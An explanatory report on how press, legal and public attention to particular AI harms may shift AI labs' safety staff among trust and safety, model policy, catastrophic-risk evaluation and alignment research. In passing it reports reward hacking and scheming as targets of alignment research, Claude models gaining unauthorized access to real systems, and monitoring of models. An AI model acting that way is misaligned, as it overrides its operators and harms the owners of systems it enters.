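# How public attention to specific AI harms affects the division of safety staff inside AI labs

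## The kinds of safety work in an AI lab and why their balance is disputed

AI labs, the companies that build large AI models and sell access to them, employ people to keep those models from causing harm. Some work on the safety of products already in use. These include chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and agents, which run on the same models and carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Others study how a more capable model might help someone kill thousands of people or might escape its developers' control. Labs call both kinds of work "safety", and the two share budgets, computers and, to some degree, researchers. When one harm fills the news, the response to it may therefore come at the expense of work on another.

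### Four kinds of work

Trust and safety staff detect, limit and respond to misuse of a product and injury to its users. Much of the job is triage. OpenAI's job posting *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* describes a team that covers urgent cases around the clock, and warns applicants that they may see sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing material. When a user seems to threaten another person, staff read the conversation and judge whether the danger is imminent and serious enough to tell the police. OpenAI described that step in *Helping people when they need it most*, and said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. At Anthropic, this work belongs to the Safeguards team, which writes the usage policy, runs classifiers (models that scan conversations for violations as they happen) and closes abusive accounts, according to *Building safeguards for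 Claude* (2025).

Model policy staff decide how a model should respond in sensitive situations and turn those decisions into training. A student who asks how a virus spreads and a person who wants to make it spread faster may use many of the same words, so the staff have to specify which requests are acceptable. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager*, another job posting, assigns this work to a specialist in chemical and biological risk. The specialist builds a taxonomy of risks and request types, which engineers use to prepare training data, write tests and set up monitoring.

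Catastrophic-risk evaluation tests whether a model could enable mass harm, for example through biological weapons, cyberattack or loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. OpenAI calls this work preparedness, after its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a safety framework in which a lab names the severe risks it tests for and what it will do at set danger levels. The 2025 version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *AI Safety Part I* (Stamos, 2026), a lecture for a Stanford course on trust and safety, summarizes OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or at least $100 billion in damage. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* describes a typical task, in which the specialist helps choose the questions and scenarios for a test of biological misuse, helps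 decide what result would count as success for an attacker, and turns the findings into a short judgment of the risk.

Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than today's, largely by running experiments on models. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes one line of work, on what the company calls confessions. Researchers train a model to answer a question and then report honestly where the answer fell short. The shortcoming might be an invented fact, an ignored instruction, reward hacking (earning a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the grading) or scheming (covertly pursuing an aim its developers did not give it). The team also studies whether such methods still work as models become more capable and their tasks grow longer.

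Part of the dispute is about timing. Stamos gives alignment a time horizon of 4 to 25 years and treats trust and safety as immediate. He tells students that trust and safety people have decades of experience with problems "the AI safety field is just discovering." On that view, a lab that puts researchers on distant problems neglects people it is hurting now. Alignment's horizon has since shortened, and by August 2026 it was an operational problem too. That month OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened monitoring and security around its newest models.

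### Where the kinds of work overlap

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users who say they want to die, and described the method in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Staff first mapped the possible harms and measured how often they arose, estimating that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They wrote taxonomies of good and bad responses, which outside experts reviewed. More than 170 clinicians contributed, some writing ideal answers and others rating the model's. OpenAI then trained the model further and revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave.

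On more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new model behaved as desired 91% of the time by OpenAI's automated grading, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, so these results don't measure failure rates in ordinary use. The desired behavior is also partly a matter of opinion, since the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

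The project's purpose was to protect users, which is trust and safety work, and its taxonomies are model policy work. It also trained a model to behave as people intend and then checked whether the training held, which is what alignment researchers do. A count by purpose would put the whole project under user protection, while a count by method would move a good part of it to alignment. One reasonable objection to counting by method is that alignment research, strictly understood, looks for methods that will still work on much more capable systems, and improving answers to a person in crisis doesn't necessarily teach anyone much about that. But the techniques can have other uses. OpenAI built a way to recognize danger that emerges only gradually in a conversation, for cases of self-harm and harm to others, and then raised the possibility of using similar methods in biology and cybersecurity.

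Sorting harms by their cause also leaves it unclear which kind of safety work covers the suicidal user. Stamos distinguishes misuse, where a person uses AI as a tool, from alignment failures, where the AI system itself is the cause, and accidents, where the system does damage unintentionally. The suicidal user's case is closest to an accident, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, because the user isn't misusing the chatbot and the chatbot isn't pursuing a goal of its own. None of the four kinds of safety work specializes in accidents.

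The other kinds of safety work overlap just as much. OpenAI's *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* requires "a strong grasp of AI alignment literature" because the job covers both how a model could escape control and how a criminal could use one. Another preparedness role, *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, involves applying interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and other alignment methods. Alignment staff in OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* role study long-term questions of supervision and also build monitoring systems that the company uses today.

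Department names are an unreliable guide to safety work, and comparing "trust and safety" at OpenAI and Anthropic by team name would mean comparing different jobs. OpenAI has a group called Alignment, but *Researcher, Misalignment Research* places a team on future misalignment in a different department, Safety Systems. That department also includes the team in *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, which both responds to incidents and does alignment work, because it collects real failures by agents and turns them into training meant to prevent repeats. Anthropic's Safeguards team deals with child safety and self-harm, and also tests whether Claude would help someone build chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* names two other teams, Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science, as publishers of its research on emerging risks.

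The boundaries between kinds of safety work also change over time. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion (the use of AI to sway people's opinions). *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns that risk to the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A count of catastrophic-risk work before and after that date could therefore show a fall even if nobody had stopped working on persuasion. Job titles can mislead in the same way. The current model policy posting lists the team's main concerns as catastrophic risk, mental health, teen safety and multimodal safety (images and sound as well as text), whereas a closed version of OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* lists misinformation and health.

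### Salience and how to measure it

Salience is how much attention the press, the public, courts and regulators give to a particular harm at a given time. Researchers cannot observe it directly, and the executives who assign staff are unlikely to answer surveys about which harms concern them. Epstein and Segal (2000) described the same problem with Supreme Court justices, whom scholars cannot survey about which cases they find important. In *Measuring Issue Salience*, they proposed press coverage as a substitute that other researchers can reproduce. Press coverage is an imperfect substitute for labs because it shows what an executive probably saw, which may differ from what changed a hiring plan.

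In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 articles published by outlets in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to identify the AI harms in them and sort these into seven categories. In American outlets, 37.3% of articles covered social, economic and environmental harm, 31.1% covered malicious use, and 20.0% covered failures and limits of AI systems themselves. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it, the category closest to a chatbot user's self-harm, was among the least covered in every country. In a companion study of 27 countries, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), the same researchers found that existential risks ranked fifth of six categories in coverage, ahead of only environmental risks.

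These figures have two weaknesses here: the samples stop in October 2024, before most of the harms listed below became prominent, and the categories are too broad. The category for failures of AI systems includes both chatbots with guardrails that break easily, which left-leaning American outlets wrote about, and human extinction, which right-leaning outlets wrote about. These problems would need different staff, but a single percentage cannot show which one was getting attention. A better measure would track each harm separately, month by month.

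Lawsuits are more specific, because a complaint names a defendant, an injury and a date, and the lab has to answer it. They tend to involve harms with an identifiable victim. Their number depends on how cases are grouped. OpenAI, responding to suits over users' mental health, expected the new cases to join an existing consolidated proceeding, so the same events could count as several lawsuits or as one. Legislative hearings also have a date and a subject, but they reflect what legislators chose to pursue.

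Polls measure public opinion directly, but their questions tend to be about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% of American adults held that view in February 2026. In October, 64% said AI was developing too fast in an AP-NORC poll, according to Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The two pollsters asked different questions, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows no sign that the serious security incidents of the summer in between affected opinion. When pollsters do ask about a particular harm, it may be one that no safety team handles. For example, Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Concern also differs by party. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are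 rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

The following harms drew the most attention between 2023 and late 2026, with a marker for when each was prominent.

- **Extinction, 2023:** after public warnings from researchers and lab leaders, 28 countries acknowledged the risks of the most advanced AI in November's Bletchley Declaration, which Stamos lists among the main international steps.
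- **Self-harm by chatbot users, 2025:** OpenAI announced new protections on September 2, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).
- **Violence, from 2025:** OpenAI disclosed that its reviewers might report imminent threats against other people to the police.
- **Sexual deepfakes, by 2026:** Stamos gives AI-made child sexual abuse material as a standard example of misuse "happening now."
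- **Agents acting outside their instructions, July 2026:** Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.
- **Cyberattack, August 2026:** OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its coming model Astra, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

### What it would mean for staff to shift

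The question is whether more public attention to one harm changes how a lab divides its safety effort. No lab publishes a full breakdown of its safety staff, and "divides" can refer to several things that can change independently.

The number of people doing one kind of safety work can easily rise while their share of safety staff falls. Suppose a lab has 100 alignment researchers and 100 trust and safety staff, and after a scandal it hires 20 more of the former and 100 more of the latter. Alignment research has grown by a fifth, but its share of the total has dropped from 50% to 37.5%. An executive who said alignment research had grown and a researcher who said it had lost ground could both be right. Counting salaries instead of people would change the shares again, since OpenAI advertised $189,000 to $210,000 for a safety response analyst and $250,000 to $445,000 for an alignment science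 researcher, before equity.

Changing who a team reports to does not change its size or its share of the lab's safety staff. But if a lab moves an alignment team into the department responsible for product releases, someone else sets the team's priorities.

A lab can shift computing power without hiring anyone. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to the findings about Astra. OpenAI expanded the automated monitoring of its models, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Many research workloads stayed on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment workloads. These changes took weeks, much less time than recruiting a research team. But the 20% figure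 covers only monitoring, so it is a poor guide to how much computing power alignment researchers get for their own experiments.

Public attention to user harm may crowd out alignment research by drawing away people, computing power or management attention. Attention to extinction, cyberattack or uncontrolled agents may instead crowd out work on present harms. Pressure over one harm may also lead to expansion, where the whole safety effort grows and several kinds of work gain. Or attention may have no real effect on the division of staff. This includes decoupling, where a lab adopts a policy, a title or a team for outside audiences but its actual work changes little. More than one of these effects can occur at once, as in the lab with the 120 new hires, where alignment research gained staff but became a smaller share of the total.

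## Why attention to a harm might move staff: theory and the record of social media companies

Executives decide how many people a lab hires for each kind of safety work, and they can think seriously about only a few problems at a time. In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, Ocasio (1997) built a theory of company behavior on that limit. He argued that what decision-makers do depends on which issues and answers they focus on, and that their focus depends on the situation and on how the firm's rules, resources and relationships direct issues into particular meetings and procedures.

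Suppose a newspaper reports that a chatbot encouraged a user's suicide. Within a day or two, the chief executive hears about it from the press office, the lawyers and perhaps a senator's letter. A worrying result from an alignment experiment may get no further than a research meeting. Ocasio's theory implies that the lab will add people to whichever work deals with the harm its executives heard about. That would be trust and safety and model policy after a suicide, or alignment research and monitoring after an agent breaks into another company's computers.

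The "answers" in the theory matter too, because executives under pressure are likely to choose a response that someone at the lab can already offer. A lab with a strong classifier team may therefore respond to almost any scandal with more classifiers. Labs will probably also react differently to the same event. Hoffman and Ocasio (2001) argued in *Not All Events Are Attended Equally* that people's group, organization and industry all shape how they attend to outside events. A lab whose founders feared human extinction might spend weeks on a loss-of-control incident that newspapers barely covered.

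### Liability, regulation, customers and recruits

A lawsuit also gives executives a financial reason to respond. Because most cases involve an identifiable victim, liability mainly gives labs a reason to staff trust and safety and model policy. A lab can defend itself better if it shows that it detected the danger and had trained its model to respond well, while research on future systems helps little against a claim about last year's product. That pattern may change as agents do more damage, since a company whose servers an agent has broken into is also an identifiable victim.

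Liability can also discourage some safety work. Lawyers may advise against research into how often a product hurts people, because plaintiffs could obtain the results and use them in court. A lab facing lawsuits might then hire more people to handle urgent reports and fewer to measure how common the harm is.

A law that requires a task is likely to add staff to that work and keep them there after the scandal fades, because somebody still has to do it. Germany's 2017 Network Enforcement Act, for example, gave large social networks 24 hours after a complaint to remove manifestly illegal posts, which takes moderators. Similarly, a law on children's safety would mean more trust and safety staff, and a law requiring tests for biological weapons would mean more catastrophic-risk evaluators. Alignment research is harder to mandate, because a regulator can't order a lab to discover a new method.

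Customers can act faster than courts or legislatures. For social media companies, the most important customers were advertisers. *Empire and the megamachine*, a comparison of two controversies over social media content, links the platforms' emphasis on "brand safety" (keeping advertisements away from offensive material) to advertisers' aversion to risk. AI labs depend more on subscribers and businesses, whose worries differ. Parents choosing a chatbot for a teenager give a lab a reason to expand its trust and safety and model policy teams. A bank that lets an agent work in its systems wants to know the agent will stay within its instructions, which gives the lab a commercial reason to fund alignment research and monitoring.

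The need to recruit mostly favors alignment teams. Researchers who can do alignment work are scarce, and many chose the field because they fear loss of control. A lab that wants to hire them needs a serious alignment team even when the news is mostly about chatbots and teenagers. Public warnings about extinction may also increase the supply of recruits. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports a complaint from researchers who focus on present harms that the alignment community has been more effective at recruiting college students.

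A difference in the supply of workers can look like one kind of safety work crowding out another. A lab can bring in hundreds of contract moderators within months, but training an alignment researcher takes years. Even if executives fully funded both trust and safety and alignment research, trust and safety would grow faster at first.

Attention to a harm may also lead to decoupling, in which a lab's formal structure changes but its work mostly does not. Meyer and Rowan (1977), who developed the idea in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organizations adopt formal structures because society expects them to, and gain legitimacy, resources and better prospects of survival by doing so. On this theory, a scandal produces a new policy, an advisory council or a head of youth wellbeing, while none of the four kinds of safety work grows much. Labs that had no scandal may adopt the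 same structures. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of research that followed Meyer and Rowan, describes how organizations in a field can come to resemble one another as expected practices spread among them.

An outsider who suspects decoupling should check whether the newly announced team has staff and computing power, and whether it can delay a release.

### The distraction argument and its mirror image

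In 2023 the dispute over attention was mainly about extinction. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial in *Nature*, argued that talk of all-powerful machines encouraged investment, weakened the case for regulation, and let a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Hanna and Bender (2023), in *Scientific American*, accused corporate labs of misdirecting regulators toward imaginary scenarios. These critics were writing about politics, but their argument extends easily to staffing. Executives who think extinction is the most important risk may spend money on alignment that would otherwise have gone to protecting users.

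In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp trace the problem to some philosophers' practice of multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of people who might ever live. If a trillion future lives are at stake, even a 1% chance of extinction counts as 10 billion expected deaths, more than the number of people now alive. A manager who accepted this arithmetic would assign every new hire to preventing extinction, no matter how badly the current product was hurting people.

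Few companies could behave like that for long, because they answer to customers and courts. Müller and Spielkamp's evidence on money also concerns a grantmaker's budget rather than a lab's spending on staff. They cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research focused on alignment. Without a comparable figure for work on present harms, that total can't show an imbalance.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) state the argument formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives over policy, public discussion that companies frame around future risks, and legislation aimed at future AI. The second premise is that these effects distract from real harms today.

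The philosophers find little support for the first premise. They argue that ChatGPT's success more simply explains both the boom in investment and the rise in fear. As for legislation, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They reply to the second premise that one cause can sometimes gain attention and resources without another losing them. They concede that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

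Swoboda and colleagues make a good case about public debate, although one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Their case is weaker for a single lab. A legislature can pass a deepfake bill and a catastrophic-risk bill in the same session, but a researcher who spends a month on one problem can't spend that month on the other.

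People who fear loss of control make the opposite complaint. Bristow and colleagues describe their worry that dealing only with present harms is like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. A forum post, *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, includes the retort that the distraction argument is itself a distraction from possible extinction, but concedes that people have only so much attention to give to AI. In a lab, a scandal over teenagers' safety would then take up executives' time and pull researchers onto urgent repairs, delaying longer experiments.

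The reverse complaint initially seems more plausible as an account of how companies behave, because most outside pressure on a lab concerns injuries that have already happened, and nobody can sue over a future extinction. Its advantage has shrunk since 2023 because agents have caused security incidents that reporters, customers and regulators can point to.

How a lab should divide its effort is a separate question. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, Price (2023) argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the Space Shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers' warnings. NASA management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure risk of 1 in 100,000, but engineers estimated about 1 in 100 launches. By Price's rule, a year of little news coverage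 would be a poor reason for a lab to shrink its catastrophic-risk team.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* also assumes that resources are limited, but recommends that policymakers and researchers devote most of their time to more urgent risks. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 article for Time, see less conflict because work on current problems could also help prevent extinction. Whether it does depends on the project. A better way to detect when a model is deceiving a user might help with both, while a faster queue for abuse reports would probably help only with current problems.

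Price also mentions that other parts of an organization may resent the attention and resources that its safety team receives. If so, alignment researchers and trust and safety staff may both be competing with the product teams. Whether alignment loses money to trust and safety then depends largely on how a lab sets its budget. If executives fix the total for safety first and divide it afterwards, each new moderator leaves less money for researchers. If they pay for the response to a scandal out of product revenue, alignment need not lose any money, though it may still lose some of the executives' time.

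### An experiment on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each treatment group read five news headlines with short lead texts on AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, to keep the tone the same across topics.

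Reading about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. Their rating of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, although of these two increases only the February one was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

One result did suggest distraction. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after the same correction. Hoes and Gilardi ran the June experiment partly to check their earlier findings, and it found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, consistent with no effect. Participants in June also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever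 headlines they had read.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study as evidence for the general claim in its title. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

The experiments help with one step of the argument about AI labs. If warnings about extinction don't reduce public concern over bias or misinformation, they probably don't reduce the public pressure on labs to deal with those harms. But a survey participant can rate both risks highly, while an executive with money for ten new employees has to decide how many will work on each. A court date or an important customer may lead the executive to choose differently from what either the public or the executive personally worries about most.

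The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines in one sitting, whereas a scandal can last for months. They mainly tested whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms. The worry about alignment staff is that attention to present harms reduces long-term work, and evidence of the first effect wouldn't establish the second.

### Growth, share and transfers

Suppose a lab has 50 trust and safety staff and 50 alignment staff when injuries to its users cause a scandal. The lab might respond by hiring 90 more people for trust and safety and 10 more for alignment. Or it might hire nobody and move 10 people from alignment to trust and safety.

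| | Trust and safety | Alignment | All safety staff | Alignment's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the scandal | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| After hiring 90 and 10 | 140 | 60 | 200 | 30% |
| After moving 10 people | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40% |

Hiring leaves alignment with a smaller share than the transfer does, 30% against 40%, but with 20 more people. Anyone who looked only at shares would conclude that the hiring lab had treated alignment worse. The transfer is probably more harmful to the research, because it takes away people who know the experiments and it can happen in a week.

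The 60 alignment staff may still be worse off, because each may have less computing power. If the original 50 shared 1,000 chips for their experiments, each had 20. If the lab then diverts 100 chips to scanning conversations for signs of distress, 900 remain for 60 people, or 15 each, which is a quarter less than before.

Whether crowding out occurred also depends on the lab's earlier hiring plans. If it had planned to hire 20 alignment researchers that year and cut the number to 10 after the scandal, then crowding out occurred even though the team grew. If it had planned to hire none, all 10 hires resulted from the scandal. The table would be the same in both cases. Outsiders rarely see a lab's hiring plans, so they have to estimate them from its previous growth or from similar labs that had no scandal.

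### What social media companies did

Facebook hired many more safety staff after public criticism. In May 2017, after users had broadcast killings and suicides, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would add 3,000 people to the 4,500 who reviewed reported posts. That autumn, while Congress was investigating Russian use of the platform during the 2016 election, Facebook promised to increase its safety and security staff from 10,000 to 20,000 by the end of 2018. In 2021, it reported having 40,000. These totals included contractors and covered many different jobs.

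The timing fits the theory that attention leads to hiring, and most of the jobs dealt with the harms in the news. But Facebook's total number of employees nearly tripled between the end of 2017 and 2021, so it would probably have added some of these jobs without any scandal.

Facebook, Twitter and YouTube made 252 substantial changes to their user policies between 2007 and early 2021. Changes became more likely as critical articles accumulated in 26 American and British news outlets. Each additional unit of negative coverage since a platform's last change was associated with a 6% higher likelihood of another change. The association was mostly limited to the first three months after a change and had disappeared by about 32 weeks.

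Platforms tended to make fewer policy changes when there was more coverage of regulatory action or when rivals had recently changed their own policies. This does not fit well with the idea that companies respond mainly to governments or copy one another. However, news about regulation is a rough measure of legal duties, and the analysis ignored the subject of each policy change, so a new privacy rule that followed stories about misinformation would count as a response. Even a rule that addresses the reported harm may need no new employees, so the pattern is better evidence that platforms react to bad press than that they hire because of it.

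More is known about staffing at Twitter, because a regulator demanded the numbers. Elon Musk bought the company, now called X, in October 2022. In June 2023, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to demand information about how the company was dealing with online hate. According to eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, X had cut its trust and safety staff by 30% worldwide since the purchase. The number of trust and safety engineers had fallen by 80%, and the number of moderators it employed directly by 52%.

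X lost more of its technical capacity than the overall figure of 30% suggests. Its median response also became 20% slower for reports of hateful posts and 75% slower for reports of hateful direct messages. Response times are useful evidence because they reflect the service users receive, whatever the company calls its teams, though many other things changed at X during the same period. X supplied the figures itself, and eSafety described some of the company's original answers as incorrect, significantly incomplete or irrelevant.

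X also told eSafety that it had no full-time staff dedicated to hateful conduct anywhere in the world, although broader teams worked on the issue. It still had a public policy against such conduct. This looks somewhat like decoupling, although keeping a policy after most of the people enforcing it have gone is different from adopting one for show.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced about 21,000 job cuts in November 2022 and March 2023. The announcements didn't give a total for safety staff. In September 2022, Meta had already disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, roughly two dozen people who looked for possible harms in products before release. Meta said most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company. This team was perhaps the closest social media equivalent of an AI lab's long-term safety staff, but it was small, and it closed when Meta was under financial pressure,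 not in response to a particular scandal.

It is hard to tell from these companies whether safety staff stay once attention fades, because attention hardly faded. Critical coverage of the platforms increased from 2018, when newspapers revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data, and Facebook's safety staff kept growing until at least 2021. Twitter made its cuts under a new owner and intense scrutiny, and Meta made its own while revenue was falling. Both cases suggest that bad press doesn't protect safety jobs when an owner wants to save money.

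The comparison with AI labs is also limited because social media companies had no large group of researchers trying to control much more capable future systems. Their record can show that scandals lead companies to add moderators, but it provides little evidence on whether similar hiring at AI labs leaves fewer people working on alignment.

### Telling the explanations apart

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. If attention causes hiring, new jobs should appear after coverage rises, and more of them at the lab in the news than at its rivals. A scandal can't explain jobs that the lab advertised before it. If every lab grows at the same rate, rising revenue is a likely explanation. A burst of hiring shortly before a law takes effect suggests that labs are hiring to comply with it. Written rules can change within weeks and contractors can start within months, but alignment researchers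 can take longer to hire, so a lack of new ones three months after an incident would be weak evidence that attention had no effect.

We can tell whether attention to a harm crowds out alignment work or expands it by comparing the number of alignment staff with what it would otherwise have been. Comparing how a lab responds to different kinds of scandal is a sharper test. Ocasio's theory implies that a user's suicide and an AI agent's escape should pull staff toward different teams. If the lab hires moderators after both, its familiar way of responding may matter more than the harm itself.

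A change in the number of trust and safety staff is hard to interpret without knowing how much the whole company grew. If trust and safety doubles while the lab also doubles, the scandal may have had no effect. If it doubles while the rest of the lab barely grows, attention is a better explanation, especially if a larger scandal elsewhere brought a larger increase. If a lab responds to months of front-page coverage by creating a new title with two people under it, that would suggest decoupling.

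Whether staffing changes persist takes the longest to observe. Staff hired to meet a legal duty should still be there a year after coverage fades, provided the law remains in force. Staff hired mainly to reassure customers are more likely to leave or move to the next problem, and a decoupled team may keep its name after most of its staff have left. A fair test needs a period in which attention fell but the company's owner and finances stayed much the same, and neither Twitter nor Meta had such a period.

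## Headcounts and job postings

No lab publishes a breakdown of its safety staff, so outsiders have to rely on a columnist's estimate, a witness's testimony, figures that an Australian regulator demanded from small chatbot companies, and several studies of labs' careers pages. Together these sources give a fair idea of how few safety staff there are and how heavily labs are now recruiting salespeople. They are much less useful for working out how labs divide their safety staff, because most of them combine the different kinds of safety work or cover only one.

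### How many people work on safety

In a March column for Bloomberg, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a "rough estimate" of how many people have safety jobs at the leading AI companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, the figure was about 373 full-time staff out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

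Mentat's main complaint is that nobody knows how Olson defined or counted safety jobs. The estimate doesn't separate alignment research from trust and safety or policy work. The average also hides large differences between companies. Mentat gives two or three safety staff for xAI and roughly 200 for OpenAI. If Olson's total includes those figures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had only about 170 between them. That seems low for two companies that each run several safety teams, so the definition may have been narrower for them than for OpenAI.

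The best figure for a single lab comes from a courtroom. In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's future. He said about 200 people worked on safety there, as The Verge reported in *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. Kolter also listed the groups they belonged to:

- the safety systems team, which works on guardrails and evaluations
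- the preparedness team, which applies the company's safety framework
- the alignment team, which helps train models to act in line with human values
- the model policy team, which develops the Model Spec
- other teams that focus on investigations.

The list covers all four kinds of safety work, but the report of the testimony doesn't give a number for any group, so the alignment team could have 20 people or 100. A board member's court testimony is a better source for the total than an outsider's tally, although OpenAI was a defendant and had a reason to define safety broadly. It is unclear whether the 200 include contractors or the analysts who handle urgent cases around the clock. When asked about two safety teams that OpenAI had dissolved, Kolter said other teams were doing some of their research, which a count by team name would have missed.

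A much narrower count for the previous year, in the forum post *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at 15 for OpenAI and 30 for Google DeepMind. The post's author estimated the numbers from the labs' research agendas and publications, and included only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability. The author said the estimates might be too low, partly because they left out people who work on safety some of the time.

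Kolter's total for OpenAI is about 13 times as large as the forum post's. OpenAI grew between the two counts, but most of the gap must come from their different definitions. Comparing a narrow count from before a scandal with a broad count from afterwards would therefore show an enormous expansion even if the lab had hired nobody.

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) contains the only headcount that describes a change over time. In August 2024, a former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most intellectual work) had left. They left a year before self-harm by chatbot users became prominent, so attention to that harm can't have caused their departures. The count also omits replacements, and someone who had just left over a disagreement might define the group differently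 from someone who stayed.

### What a regulator learned from chatbot companies

Australia's eSafety Commissioner obtained X's staffing figures in 2023 and later required four companies that sell AI companions (chatbots designed to act as friends or romantic partners) to report how many people they employed in trust and safety on September 30, 2025. The regulator can enforce these demands through civil penalties, which makes the answers more reliable than a press statement, though X's answers still contained errors.

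eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* gives the staff numbers, along with the number of user reports between July and September 2025 that the companies confirmed as violations of their rules.

| Company | Trust and safety staff | Reports of pornography | Reports of child sexual exploitation | Reports of self-harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Character.AI | 37 | 3,164 | 1,527 | 642 |
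| Chai | 6.5 | 504 | 8 | 28 |
| Chub AI | 0 | No rule | 47 | No rule |
| Nomi | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Nomi had seven employees. It told the regulator that they spent some time on trust and safety, but that none had it as a dedicated job.

Character.AI's answer is the most useful because it divides the 37 by role. Eleven were contracted moderators, five were moderators on its own staff, five were engineers who spent at least half their time on trust and safety, and 16 did other trust and safety work. A count of employees alone would have included only five of the 16 moderators. Olson counted full-time staff, and if that excluded contractors, the estimate could have missed most of the moderators at some companies. Such a count could also miss a lab's response to a scandal if the lab hired a moderation contractor.

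Part-time work causes a similar problem. Chai's total of 6.5 includes engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on trust and safety. Character.AI's answer used a 50% threshold, which would exclude all of those engineers.

The reports help show whether a team is large enough for its work. Character.AI had nearly six times as many trust and safety staff as Chai but nearly ten times as many confirmed reports. A company can therefore have more staff but less time for each case, and a lab that doubled its trust and safety team after a scandal could still fall behind if its users doubled too. But reports measure harm imperfectly, because a company with a hard-to-find report button will receive few of them. eSafety considered even Character.AI's trust and safety staff limited for its number of users, although they made up a substantial part of the company.

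These figures cover a single date, so they can't show how many of its 37 people Character.AI hired because of public pressure. The companies changed their products after eSafety contacted them. Character.AI restricted open-ended chat and introduced age checks, Chai restricted free access, and Nomi improved its detection of self-harm and child sexual abuse material. Chub AI withdrew from Australia. The regulator's list of changes includes no new staff, which is a reason not to treat hiring as the only sign that a company has responded. Blocking teenagers from a product can protect them more than adding a few moderators, and it may reduce the company's moderation work.

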